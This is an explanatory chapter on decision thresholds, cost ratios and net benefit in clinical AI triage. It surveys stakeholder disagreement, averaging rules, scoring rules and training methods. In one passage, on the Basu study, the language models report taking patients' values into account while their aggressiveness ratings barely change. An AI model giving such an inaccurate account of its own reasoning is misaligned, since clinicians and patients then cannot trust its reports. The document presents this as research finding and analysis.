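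## When stakeholders disagree about the trade-off

A hospital that asks its doctors, nurses and patients for a threshold will get many different answers. Some answers differ because people disagree about how likely an emergency is, and others because they disagree about how bad each error would be. The hospital has to separate the two, because evidence can settle disagreements about probabilities but not about values.

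### Separating facts from values

You can tell them apart by asking each person for both a probability and a threshold. The table shows three pairs of colleagues, each pair discussing one caller.

| Pair | Nurse's probability and threshold | Doctor's probability and threshold | Advice | Source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15%, 10% | 6%, 10% | Nurse: go. Doctor: stay | Probability |
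| B | 12%, 10% | 12%, 20% | Nurse: go. Doctor: stay | Harms |
| C | 6%, 5% | 15%, 10% | Both: go | Both, but hidden |

A better model could end the dispute in pair A, but not in pair B. The people in pair C agree by coincidence, and would disagree about a caller to whom they both gave a 7% probability. A quick check is to ask each person to assume the other's probability is right. In pair A, each would then give the other's advice, while in pair B nobody's advice would change.

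A threshold can still hide a disagreement about facts because it depends on how well treatment works, as the thresholds for preventing clots do. The interviewer should therefore also ask what each person expects to happen to a patient who is treated late.

### How far apart people are

In *Variability of physicians’ thresholds for neuroimaging in children with recurrent headache*, Daymont, McDonald and colleagues (2014) removed disagreement about probability by stating the risk. They asked Canadian specialists to imagine sitting on a guideline committee. A well-validated prediction rule had sorted children with recurrent headaches into six groups by their risk of a treatable disease, and the specialists said whether each group should routinely have a brain scan. Anyone who would scan a group has a threshold at or below that group's risk, so the answers show how thresholds vary.

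| Risk of treatable disease | Physicians who would scan | Cost ratio at this threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 1 |
| 10% | 99% | 9 |
| 4% | 93% | 24 |
| 1% | 54% | 99 |
| 0.4% | 25% | 249 |
| 0.01% | 4% | 9,999 |

The 7% who would not scan at a 4% risk consider a missed disease less than 24 times as bad as a needless scan. The 4% who would scan at a risk of one in 10,000 consider it at least 9,999 times as bad. Careless answers probably don't explain this spread, because no respondent recommended scanning a lower-risk group after rejecting it for a higher-risk one. At a 1% risk, 67% of subspecialists would scan, compared with 39% of community paediatricians.

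Only 35% of the physicians contacted replied, and those who answered the first email favored scanning more than those who needed a reminder. Some of the spread in their answers may also reflect different beliefs about the facts, because each physician had to guess how much a late diagnosis harms these children. Daymont and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever measure that harm.

Patients and physicians differ too. *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 37 studies that compared their preferences. Most asked people to choose between treatments and worked out how much each feature, such as survival or side effects, mattered to them. Others measured the smallest benefit or largest risk that people would accept, which involves a similar trade-off to a threshold probability of disease but is not the same measure.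 In one of these, Gandhi and colleagues asked how much five more years of a hormone treatment for breast cancer would have to improve survival to be worth taking.

| Smallest worthwhile gain in survival | Physicians | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 0% | 30% |
| 1% to 5% | 83% | 26% |
| 5% to 20% | 15% | 20% |
| Over 20% | 0% | 17% |

Most of the physicians gave similar answers, while the patients' answers were spread across the whole range. A hospital that replaced the physicians' typical answer with the patients' average would still be using a figure that suits few patients.

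Patients don't consistently tolerate more risk than physicians either. For rectal cancer, patients would accept a 20% chance of regrowth to avoid major surgery, while physicians would accept 5%. The surgery usually leaves the patient with a permanent stoma, which may explain why patients would risk so much to avoid it. For endometrial cancer, patients would skip radiotherapy only if the risk of recurrence was at most 2%, while physicians would skip it at 10%.

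Some of the gap may come from the survey method. In a colorectal cancer study by Solomon and colleagues, patients appeared more willing than physicians to accept a loss to avoid chemotherapy under the time trade-off (21.4% against 12.7%), but less willing under the standard gamble (2.5% against 5.9%). The physicians also answered by post, while the patients answered in person.

People's priorities also change with the decision. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026), 777 US adults judged trade-offs in automated decisions about prison sentences, hiring, mortgages and health insurance. In all four areas, between 68% and 80% chose accuracy over equal treatment of groups. When the choice was between equal treatment and the privacy of people in the training data, 76% chose equal treatment for hiring and 63% for prison sentences, but 60% chose privacy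 for mortgages. The survey offered no neutral answer, so some respondents may not have cared much either way. It did not compare false positives with false negatives, so it can't provide a cost ratio. But the results suggest that a hospital should not reuse a ratio agreed for chest pain in, say, psychiatric triage without asking again.

### When the choice of system needs no agreement

The usual clinical response to disagreement is to plot the decision curve over every threshold that people hold. If one system has the highest net benefit across the whole range, everyone would choose it.

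Suppose three people on a hospital committee, Ann, Ben and Carla, hold thresholds of 2%, 10% and 40%. They therefore consider a missed emergency 49, 9 and 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, respectively. The table adds two cutoffs to the earlier emergency assistant example and gives the net benefit per 1,000 callers under each person's values.

| Cutoff | Emergencies sent in | Unnecessary trips | Ann (2%) | Ben (10%) | Carla (40%) |
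|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 97 | 500 | **87** | 41 | −236 |
| 5% | 90 | 300 | 84 | 57 | −110 |
| 10% | 80 | 180 | 76 | **60** | −40 |
| 20% | 60 | 80 | 58 | 51 | 7 |
| 40% | 35 | 20 | 35 | 33 | **22** |
| Send everyone | 100 | 900 | 82 | 0 | −500 |
| Send no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bold figures are the points on the decision curve. Each is higher than both defaults in its column, so all three people would install the assistant. But each figure is calculated with the assistant acting at that person's own threshold. If the hospital sets a single cutoff of 10%, Ann would rather send everyone in, and Carla would rather have no assistant. None of the five cutoffs beats both defaults for all three people.

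This is much easier when the range of views is narrower. With a cutoff of 10%, the assistant beats both defaults for anyone whose threshold is between 2.7% and 30.8%. If every committee member's threshold is in that range, the committee can install the assistant at 10% knowing that everyone prefers it to either default, even though some would like a different cutoff.

### Individual and negotiated thresholds

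Instead of using a common cutoff, the assistant could ask each caller how they weigh the two errors and apply that caller's own threshold. This suits decisions that mainly affect the caller, but it works less well when the emergency department is full, because a caller like Ann then takes up time that someone else needs.

A hospital could therefore let people choose within limits. One physician in the survey by Daymont and colleagues commented that parents' preferences should not count when a child's risk is very high but should count when it is lower. Similarly, a guideline could recommend a scan when the risk is above 10%, advise against one when it is below 0.01%, and leave the decision to the family in between.

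When one rule must cover everybody, a committee can negotiate it. Discussion lets members correct each other's factual errors, but the result also depends on who gives way. Daymont and colleagues asked physicians whether they would change their recommendation for the 1% group if the rest of the committee disagreed. Of those who opposed scanning, 58% said they would, compared with 33% of those who favoured it. An evenly split committee might therefore end up recommending scans because more of the opponents would give way. Membership also matters, because a committee of subspecialists would start with a majority for scanning and a committee of community paediatricians with a majority against.

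If Ann, Ben and Carla voted on the threshold, the middle one, 10%, would win. It would still win if Ann's threshold were 0.01%, because a vote doesn't measure how far the losing thresholds are from the winning one.

### The averaging problem

Averaging seems fairer, but the answer depends on what the committee averages.

| Quantity averaged | Resulting threshold | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange weights (0.020, 0.111, 0.667) | 21.0% | Catching an emergency is worth the same to everyone |
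| Thresholds (2%, 10%, 40%) | 17.3% | Benefit and harm add up to the same total for everyone |
| Odds, by geometric mean | 10.3% | No simple assumption about benefit and harm |
| Cost ratios (49, 9, 1.5) | 4.8% | An unnecessary trip is equally bad for everyone |

The assumptions come from applying the threshold formula to a group. If the aim is the highest total utility, the assistant should send a caller in when the probability is at least

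total harm / (total harm + total benefit)

where the totals add up the harm and benefit for every member. A person's threshold gives the ratio of harm to benefit but not the size of either. Suppose catching an emergency is worth 1 to each of the three. Their harms from an unnecessary trip are then 1/49, 1/9 and 2/3, which add up to 0.798, and the group's threshold is 0.798/(0.798 + 3), or 21.0%. Suppose instead that an unnecessary trip costs each of them 1. Their benefits are then 49, 9 and 1.5, and the threshold is 3/(3 + 59.5), or 4.8%.

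Ann's threshold of 2% may be low because she dreads a missed emergency, or because she hardly minds a wasted trip. The group's threshold should move towards hers if she dreads a missed emergency, because she then has a lot at stake, but if she hardly minds the trip, she has less at stake than the others. The threshold doesn't show which reason applies, so the committee has to ask her something else, and comparing the strength of different people's feelings is notoriously hard.

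This assumption changes which cutoff is best. If the committee averages the net benefits in the earlier table, which count each emergency caught as 1, the best of the five cutoffs is 20%. If it expresses them in unnecessary trips before averaging, the best is 5%. The assistant would cause 80 unnecessary trips per 1,000 callers at the 20% cutoff and 300 at the 5% cutoff.

The geometric mean gives the same threshold whether the committee starts from cost ratios or exchange weights, so the committee does not have to choose a unit. It is therefore a reasonable compromise when nobody knows how much each person has at stake, but it does not generally maximise the group's total utility.

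Averaging also gives stakeholders a reason to exaggerate. If Ann claimed a threshold of 0.01%, the group's threshold would fall from 4.8% to 0.03% with averaged cost ratios, and from 10.3% to 1.9% with the geometric mean. Her claim would barely change the result of averaging exchange weights, but if Carla claimed 99%, that method would give a threshold of 97%. Averaging the thresholds themselves is less sensitive, although Carla's claim would still raise the result to 37%.

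### Limiting the largest loss

The committee could instead choose the cutoff that keeps the largest individual loss as small as possible. A person's loss is the gap between their net benefit at the chosen cutoff and at their own best cutoff. At 10%, Ann loses 10 and Carla loses 62. At 20%, Ann loses 28, Ben 9 and Carla 15. The largest loss is smallest at 20%, so the committee would choose that cutoff, and Ann would lose the most.

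This rule protects people whom a vote would ignore, but its result still depends on the unit used to measure losses. If losses are measured in unnecessary trips, the largest loss is smallest at 5%. A related rule, which maximises the lowest net benefit, would pick 40% and give Carla exactly what she wants, only because the assistant is worth less to her than to the others.

### Comparing systems for people who differ

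If two systems' decision curves cross within the range of thresholds people hold, choosing between them also requires some kind of average across thresholds. An earlier proposal weights net benefit at each threshold by the share of people who hold it and adds up the results. Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2024), in *The continuous net benefit*, point out that this assumes a true positive is worth the same to everyone. In their example, half the population has a threshold of 10% and cares little about either error, while the other half has a threshold of 11% and faces a life-or-death decision. A useful score should then depend almost entirely on how the system performs at 11%.

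Their continuous net benefit therefore gives each threshold t a weight that reflects both the number of people and their stakes:

weight(t) = share of people with threshold t / (1/benefit + 1/harm)

continuous net benefit = sum over t of weight(t) × [TP(t)/t − FP(t)/(1 − t)]

TP(t) and FP(t) are the true and false positives per person when the system acts at t. For people who share one threshold, the expression simplifies to benefit × TP − harm × FP, so the score is the group's total utility written in terms of thresholds. The weight is small if either the benefit or the harm is small.

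The same method can combine several decisions based on one prediction. Doctors use a patient's risk of heart disease to decide whether to prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol, and whether to recommend a lifestyle programme. If the programme does half as much good as statins, its net benefit counts half as much in the total.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tested the score on two models of heart risk, a simpler one using a few patient-reported facts and a fuller one using more predictors. They assumed that thresholds for statins average 10% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and that people differ only in how much statins help them. The fuller model scored 7.8 per 100 people, the simpler one 7.1, and treating everyone 3.9. Giving everyone a threshold of 10% produced the same 0.7 difference between the models, so the spread of views did not affect which model to choose.

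The calculation assumes that people's thresholds are unrelated to how well the model works for them. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues admit that this will often be false, since patients with high thresholds probably differ medically from those with low ones. They also recommend reporting the score alongside the decision curve, because a single number can hide that different models are best for different people.

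### The dispute over the Brier score

The Brier score, an older summary of a model's performance, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the condition was present and 0 if it was not. In 2017, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers argued that it does not measure clinical usefulness. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace the problem to the thresholds it covers. The score equals the average Brier loss over all thresholds from 0 to 100%, including many that no clinician would use.

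Flores and colleagues accept this objection and answer it by restricting the range. If a is the lowest plausible threshold and b the highest, the bounded score takes four steps:

1. Raise every predicted probability below a to a, and lower every one above b to b.
2. Calculate the Brier score of these adjusted probabilities.
3. Subtract the Brier score that perfect predictions would get after the same adjustment.
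4. Divide by b − a.

For example, take a range of 5% to 20% and a caller with no emergency to whom the assistant gives a 30% risk. The adjusted probability is 20%, so the squared error is 0.04. A perfect prediction of zero would become 5%, with a squared error of 0.0025. The caller's score is (0.04 − 0.0025)/0.15, or 0.25, which is the average Brier loss from sending this caller in across that range. (The paper's formulas leave out a factor of two, which does not affect how models rank.)

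Scoring models only over the range of disputed thresholds can reverse their ranking. Doctors may offer tamoxifen, a preventive drug, to women whose risk of breast cancer is above a threshold, but published thresholds run from 1.66% to 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four models, one of which they had trained with a 2% threshold in mind. That model had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others, but its bounded score between 1.66% and 3% was about 18% better than theirs. When Flores and colleagues repeated the 2017 comparison, the bounded score ranked models much as net benefit at a 5% threshold did.

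They also explain why they average Brier loss instead of net benefit. Patients may agree on how bad an untreated cancer is but disagree about living with the side effects of treatment, which affect people with and without cancer alike. If the harm of an untreated cancer is 1 and the harm of treatment is c, treating someone with cancer gains 1 − c and treating someone without it loses c. The benefit and the harm add up to 1 for every patient, which is the condition under which averaging thresholds is right. Net benefit instead holds the value of a true positive constant, which does not suit patients who dislike the side effects to different degrees.

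This works well when people differ mainly in how much they mind the treatment. It does not fit the statin example, where they differ in how much the treatment helps. The bounded score also treats every threshold in the range as equally common. For a range of 2% to 40%, half the weight falls above 21%, although two of the three committee members have thresholds below that. Flores and colleagues offer another version, based on log loss, that spreads the weight evenly over log-odds and puts half of it below 10.4%. The choice of version therefore favours either the members with high thresholds or those with low ones.

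The continuous net benefit and both bounded scores assume that the system acts at each person's own threshold, so they can help a committee choose a system but not a shared cutoff. They still clearly improve on the common practice of reporting accuracy, which suits only people with a threshold of 50%. Flores and colleagues found that more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers at two machine-learning conferences in 2024 reported accuracy. A companion paper, *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025), applies similar averaging to a disagreement about facts, where people are unsure how common the condition will be.

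### Who should count

All these rules require deciding whose views count. In the formula for a group's threshold, a person who bears the consequences of neither error adds nothing to the total harm or the total benefit. On that view, patients should count for much more than the clinicians who usually set thresholds. Birch, Creel and colleagues (2022) make a similar demand in their title, *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values*.

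However, clinicians do have something at stake. In the headache survey, 95 of 114 physicians agreed that a delayed diagnosis has significant negative consequences for physicians, whereas the child bears the discomfort of a needless scan. Those who agreed were not significantly more likely to recommend scanning at a 1% risk, so the survey does not show that self-protection lowered their thresholds. Still, a committee should decide openly whether fear of blame counts as a harm. Only 59 of the 114 physicians agreed that the preferences of patients or caregivers should affect the decision about scanning.

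Patients need to understand what a threshold means for their vote on it to be useful. In *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, patients discussed a tool that recommended a mental health referral when the predicted risk of postpartum depression was above 30%. They struggled to see why the threshold was there, and one asked, "what about those people in the middle?" Showing people the consequences of each cutoff would help here too.

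A survey of the public can also obscure the views of the people most exposed to the errors. Bosri and colleagues found that minority-group participants considered automated risk assessment for prison sentences less acceptable than other participants did, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045) and did not appear in the other three scenarios.

*First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) separates the interests of those who decide from those of the people affected. Its main example is lending, where the bank loses money if a borrower defaults and a reliable applicant loses out if refused a loan. Gupta and colleagues calculate the bank's utility and that of each group of applicants, then plot the achievable combinations before anyone commits to a fairness rule. On German credit data, with separate policies for each group, maximising the utility of the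 worst-off group left the bank with about 98% of its highest possible utility. Making the groups' utilities equal cut this to less than 75%. People who had agreed on "fairness" in general might well disagree once they saw those figures. The method leaves the final choice to the people involved, who can use the results in their negotiations.

### Labels for the values in a clinical AI

A hospital that buys an AI system often gets a trade-off that somebody else has chosen. *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (Goldberg, Balicer, Bhat and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2026) proposes a label called Values In the Model to disclose that trade-off. In one of its examples, a 60-year-old man has back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that is paid for each procedure recommends an MRI, while one tuned by an insurer recommends waiting. Doctors could defend either recommendation, and the patient would not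 know whose priorities had shaped it.

To fill in the label, testers would give each system cases in which values conflict and compare its choices with those of patients, clinicians, insurers and other groups. A hospital could then see, for instance, that a system usually makes the same choice as insurers when most patients would choose differently.

*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) provides some first data for such labels. Four language models rated how aggressive their own recommendations were from 1 to 5. With no patient preference stated, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3.0, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro each averaged 2.0. GPT-5.2 rated its recommendations 4 on a heart case and 3 on a cancer case, so one label for a whole model could mislead. The study used only these two cases, and nobody checked the models' ratings against a clinician's.

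Basu also added statements of the patient's preferences, such as wanting the safest option. The models reported taking the patient's values into account every time, but their ratings changed by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. Basu reports this as 3% to 7% of the largest possible shift, but the largest possible shift is 4 points, so the correct range is 13% to 27%.

A score for aggressiveness also mixes the two sources of disagreement that the nurse and the doctor had to separate. A model may recommend more treatment because it gives more weight to the harm of a missed disease, or because it assigns a higher probability to the disease. A more useful label would give a threshold probability for each type of decision. Testers could estimate these thresholds by stating the risk in each case, as Daymont and colleagues did with physicians. A hospital could then compare them with the thresholds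 of its own patients and staff.

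## Putting a stated trade-off into an AI system

Suppose a hospital's committee has agreed that a missed emergency is 5 times as bad as an unnecessary trip, so callers should come in when their chance of an emergency is at least 16.7%. To make its assistant act on that figure, the hospital can apply a cutoff to the assistant's probabilities, state the ratio in the prompt, use a scoring rule that penalises wrong answers, or have the model trained on the trade-off.

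| Route | What it needs | What it guarantees | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| External cutoff | A probability for each caller and some locally reviewed cases | Lowering the cutoff never sends in fewer people | The scores mean something different among the hospital's own callers |
| Ratio in the prompt | A clear sentence | Nothing | The model responds to the wording instead of the number, or shifts its probabilities to suit the costs |
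| Scoring rule | Test questions with known answers | A system with accurate confidence scores best by following the rule | A model may ignore the number it reads |
| Training | Many examples and access to the model | Nothing beyond the situations tested | The behaviour does not carry over to new thresholds or wordings |

### A cutoff applied outside the model

An ordinary program can get the probability of an emergency from the model, compare it with a cutoff and give the advice, so the model never needs the harm ratio. If the model's probabilities are well calibrated, the right cutoff is p_t. Rothblum and Yona (2022) prove in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* that no other fixed cutoff then gives a higher net benefit, whatever the mix of patients.

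Language models often give poorly calibrated probabilities, so the hospital may have to find the best cutoff from its own cases:

1. Take a sample of recent callers and record the score the model gave each of them.
2. Have clinicians find out which callers really had an emergency.
3. For each possible cutoff, add the number of unnecessary trips to five times the number of missed emergencies.
4. Use the cutoff with the lowest total.

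The sample has to include callers who stayed at home, because the missed emergencies are among them. Suppose the hospital reviews 1,000 callers and finds that the model's scores are mostly too high.

| Model's score | Callers | Emergencies | Share with an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| 15% | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| 30% | 150 | 15 | 10% |
| 50% | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 80% |

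The total cost of each cutoff, counted in unnecessary trips, is then:

| Cutoff | Unnecessary trips | Missed emergencies | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 405 | 5 | 430 |
| 16.7% | 215 | 15 | 290 |
| 40% | 80 | 30 | **230** |
| 60% | 10 | 60 | 310 |

The best cutoff is 40%, although the hospital's threshold is still 16.7%. Only one in ten callers with a score of 30% has an emergency, so by the hospital's values these callers should stay at home, but a cutoff of 16.7% would send them in. Raising the cutoff to 40% misses 15 more emergencies, which count as 75 unnecessary trips, and avoids 135 unnecessary trips. With the exchange weight kept at 1/5, net benefit rises from 0.042 to 0.054.

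The hospital could instead recalibrate the scores, replacing 30% with 10%, 50% with 30% and so on, and then apply the 16.7% threshold to the corrected probabilities. This leads to the same decisions, but the corrected probabilities can also be used with any other ratio.

Either method needs enough reviewed cases near the threshold. If the hospital had reviewed only 30 callers with a score of 30% and found three emergencies, finding three more by chance would have put that group above the threshold and reversed the decision.

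*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) indicates roughly how many cases recalibration takes. The study tests language models on factual questions, so acting means giving an answer, and the probability is the chance that the answer is correct. At a threshold of 75%, the raw probabilities of one small model, OLMo 3 7B, gave a net benefit of −0.887, where never answering scores zero. Recalibrating them on 100 questions with known answers raised the net benefit to −0.042. It was 0.023 with 200 questions and 0.036 with 2,540, so most of the improvement came from the first 200.

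The correction has to come from cases similar to those where it will be used. When Moon recalibrated 12 small models on one set of trivia questions and applied the result to another set, which included many obscure subjects, the 75% cutoff did worse on average than never answering. When the two sets were swapped, the cutoff was too cautious but did not do worse on average than never answering. A hospital that uses another hospital's correction could get either result.

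### Choosing a cutoff before anyone has checked the scores

A hospital with no reviewed cases may still have a rough idea of how wrong the scores could be. Rothblum and Yona look for the cutoff with the smallest worst-case regret in that situation. They define regret as the net benefit lost by using one cutoff when another would have turned out best.

Suppose any score could be off by up to 18 percentage points in either direction. A caller with a score of 15% then has a true risk between 0% and 33%. If the hospital sends this caller in, the worst case is a true risk of 0%, which is 16.7 points below the threshold. If the caller stays at home, the worst case is a true risk of 33%, which is 16.3 points above it. The loss is proportional to this distance, so the two worst cases are almost equally bad. They are equal at a score of 15.3%, which is therefore the safest cutoff.

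In general, if the largest possible error is α and p_t is between α/2 and α, the safest cutoff is 2p_t − α. If p_t is below α/2, it is safest to act on everyone. If p_t is between α and 1 − α, the cutoff should stay at p_t, because the score can be equally wrong in both directions. A hospital with a threshold of 16.7% would therefore keep its cutoff there if it expected errors of at most 10 percentage points. The rules for high thresholds mirror those for low ones.

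The adjustment is larger if α limits only the average error, because some callers' scores could then be wrong by much more than α. For p_t below α, the formula for the cutoff becomes 1 + α − α/p_t. An average error of 18 points lowers the cutoff from 16.7% to 10%, and one of 20 points lowers it to almost zero.

Rothblum and Yona tested the method on 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury, 23% of whom died within six months. The adjusted cutoff helped when the prediction model was trained on few patients. With more training data, assuming a large error made decisions worse. The model was badly calibrated for patients who had suffered a lack of oxygen, and at some thresholds it did more harm than one of the default strategies. Assuming an average error of 20 points practically eliminated this harm. At thresholds of 16.7% or below, though, that assumption means treating almost everyone,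 so any protection there comes from hardly using the model.

The method guards against errors in an unknown direction, but it can do badly once the direction is known. In the example of 1,000 callers, the largest error was 20 points, so the formula gives a cutoff of 13.3%. That cutoff would also send in callers who scored 15%, raising the total harm to 430, compared with 230 at the best cutoff. A hospital should therefore use the adjusted cutoff only until it has reviewed some cases.

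### The ratio in a prompt

Many hospitals will use an assistant whose probabilities they cannot get at, and then the simplest option is to write the ratio into its instructions. For a cost ratio of 5, the wording could be:

> If the person has no emergency, advising them to go to the emergency department leaves them 1 unit worse off than advising them to stay home. If they do have an emergency, advising them to stay home leaves them 5 units worse off than advising them to go. First estimate the chance of an emergency from the symptoms alone. Then give the advice with the lower expected loss.

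This prompt adapts a template from *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026). It gives each cost as the difference between two pieces of advice to the same person, as the threshold formula requires. "A missed emergency costs 5" leaves out that comparison, and "Err on the side of caution" contains no ratio. The prompt could also state the 16.7% threshold so that the model doesn't have to calculate it.

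The model may still not apply the ratio exactly. Like an external program, it needs a well-calibrated probability, but nobody can correct that probability before the model uses it to give advice. The stated harms may also affect the estimate. Suppose the model doubles every probability because it was told that missed emergencies are very bad, then applies the 16.7% threshold correctly. It will send in anyone whose original estimated risk was at least 8.3%. This is equivalent to using a ratio of 11 instead of the 5 the hospital specified, because the model counted the harm of a missed emergency twice.

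The model may also skip the calculation and use a pattern learned in training, such as recommending a doctor whenever a symptom sounds serious. Yamin and colleagues found that small models both distorted probabilities and misapplied error penalties, though they note that earlier tests found frontier models fairly coherent.

### A scoring rule for confidence

A developer can also build the trade-off into the tests that models have to pass. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models make up facts partly because most tests reward guessing. These tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

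They propose that each question tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a target t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected score for giving it is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is above t. The average score over N questions is

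correct answers/N − wrong answers/N × t/(1 − t)

This is the formula for net benefit, with the penalty as the exchange weight. Answering is the action. A correct answer is a true positive, a wrong answer is a false positive, and a withheld correct answer is a false negative. Abstaining scores zero, as does acting on no one.

Confidence targets of 50%, 75% and 90% give penalties of 1, 3 and 9. The 2025 preprint mistakenly lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% target. A developer who copied it would tell the model to answer only when it is more than 75% confident, but reward it for answering when it is more than 67% confident.

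The corrected figures are in the journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026). The paper calls questions that state their own scoring "open rubric" questions. Its experiments use a rule in which a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the original rule, so the best strategy is the same. Kalai and colleagues find the new version easier to explain. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, guessing beats abstaining only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right.

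The choice of scoring rule can change which model looks better. On a test of obscure facts, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly and mostly abstained on the rest. o4-mini was more accurate, but with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it would score −0.56 and GPT-5-mini would score −0.05.

Kalai and colleagues also tried the open rubric on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more often as the target rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 each still scored worse than a model that never answered. They did better when they answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. With a penalty of 1, this method raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. Under ordinary accuracy scoring with no stated rule, it lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer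 who cared only about accuracy would have rejected it.

Small models responded much less to the target. Moon gave the rule to 12 versions of four open models. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of abstentions from 20% to 91% at a target of 75%. With that line in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% should have increased the share, but it fell by less than one percentage point. The share had little room to rise, but four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions hardly changed either. A tester who saw only the jump to 91% might have concluded that the models were following the rule.

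Moon also gave the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the target. They still barely responded to the target. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better on this comparison, but raising the target barely changed how often they abstained on their own answers.

A more basic limitation of a confidence target for triage is that it treats all wrong answers as equally bad. Suppose the assistant is 80% sure that a caller has no emergency and the target is 75%. It should then answer "stay at home", even though the caller's 20% chance of an emergency exceeds the hospital's threshold of 16.7%. To express the hospital's preference, the rule would have to penalize wrongly advising "stay" five times as heavily as wrongly advising "go". The target would then only need to determine when the assistant should pass the caller to a nurse.

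Kalai and colleagues accept targets that are "somewhat arbitrary or even random" because they are testing whether a model can follow any stated target. They consider it impractical to derive targets from real harms, because harms differ between uses, but a hospital still has to get its ratio from people.

### Training with a fixed penalty

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) use almost the same rule as a training reward. They first told 11 frontier models about penalties from 1 to 100 for a wrong answer, and the models almost never abstained. The main results come from school maths problems, which may leave less room for doubt than the obscure facts in the *Nature* study.

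They then trained small models by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded answers more likely. A correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost λ. The penalty λ is again the exchange weight, so the model should answer when its confidence is above λ/(1 + λ). The table shows results for three versions of one model on competition maths problems, with the score each would get under three penalties.

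| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Score at penalty 0 | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | **0.89** | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 0.88 | **0.81** | 0.25 |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 0.63 | 0.60 | **0.35** |

Each of these versions does best under the penalty it trained with. Across all five penalties that Mohamadi and colleagues tried, this was true for three, and versions trained with neighbouring penalties were close behind in the other two. The training therefore worked, but it built one trade-off into each model, so a hospital that changed its ratio would need a different model. Too high a penalty can also teach a model to answer nothing, as a penalty of 20 did on logic puzzles.

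An alternative is to train one model that reads the penalty in its prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues did this, and their model responded to the penalty in the right direction but only weakly. Moon had a similar problem after training OLMo 3 7B to follow targets of 50% and 90%. The model answered 31% of questions at the 50% target but only 17% at an easier target of 30%, which it had not seen in training. Training on four targets instead of two put the answer rates in the right order. Even then, adding the line "Keep your reply to a few words" made the model answer 93% of questions at a 75% target, where it should have abstained on most.

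### Training directly on net benefit

Many medical prediction models are statistical formulas, not language models, and developers usually train them to give good probabilities. The standard method, maximum likelihood, fits a model so that it assigns high probabilities to the outcomes that occurred. It gives equal weight to the whole range of probabilities, though the difference between 60% and 70% doesn't change any decision at a hospital with a threshold of 16.7%. Training for net benefit at that threshold might therefore lead to better decisions.

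Net benefit is hard to train on directly because it changes in steps. Training makes small changes to a model and follows the ones that improve the score. If a small change moves a caller's probability from 14% to 15%, neither the advice nor the net benefit changes, so the training procedure gets no signal. Net benefit jumps only when the probability crosses 16.7%.

Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*, replace the step with a slope. In ordinary net benefit, a person counts fully if the model flags them and not at all otherwise. In smooth net benefit, a person with predicted probability p counts by the fraction

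1 / (1 + e^(−k(p − t)))

where t is the threshold and k sets how steep the slope is. The score is the average of these fractions, each multiplied by 1 if the person has the condition and by minus the exchange weight if not. A caller with a probability of 26.7%, ten points above the threshold, counts as 0.52 of a person when k is 1, 0.60 when k is 4 and 0.73 when k is 10. Every small change in probability now changes the score a little, which gives the training procedure a direction to follow.

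Gorgels and colleagues start from a model trained by maximum likelihood, then raise the slope k from 1 to 4 to 10. A gentle slope gives a clearer training signal but resembles net benefit less. Even at k = 10 the curve is far from a step, so they use ordinary net benefit to choose which version of the model to keep.

The method did not consistently beat ordinary training. On data from 3,781 people in the Framingham heart study, it brought no clear improvement at thresholds around 5%, 10% or 20%. The researchers also tested it on 44 other datasets, most of them at two thresholds, and left out cases where the models could hardly differ. The table gives the average net benefit as a share of the maximum.

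| Type of model | Maximum likelihood | Smooth net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 56.7% | 57.7% |
| Generalised additive model | 59.2% | 56.3% |
| XGBoost | 67.5% | 67.2% to 67.4% |

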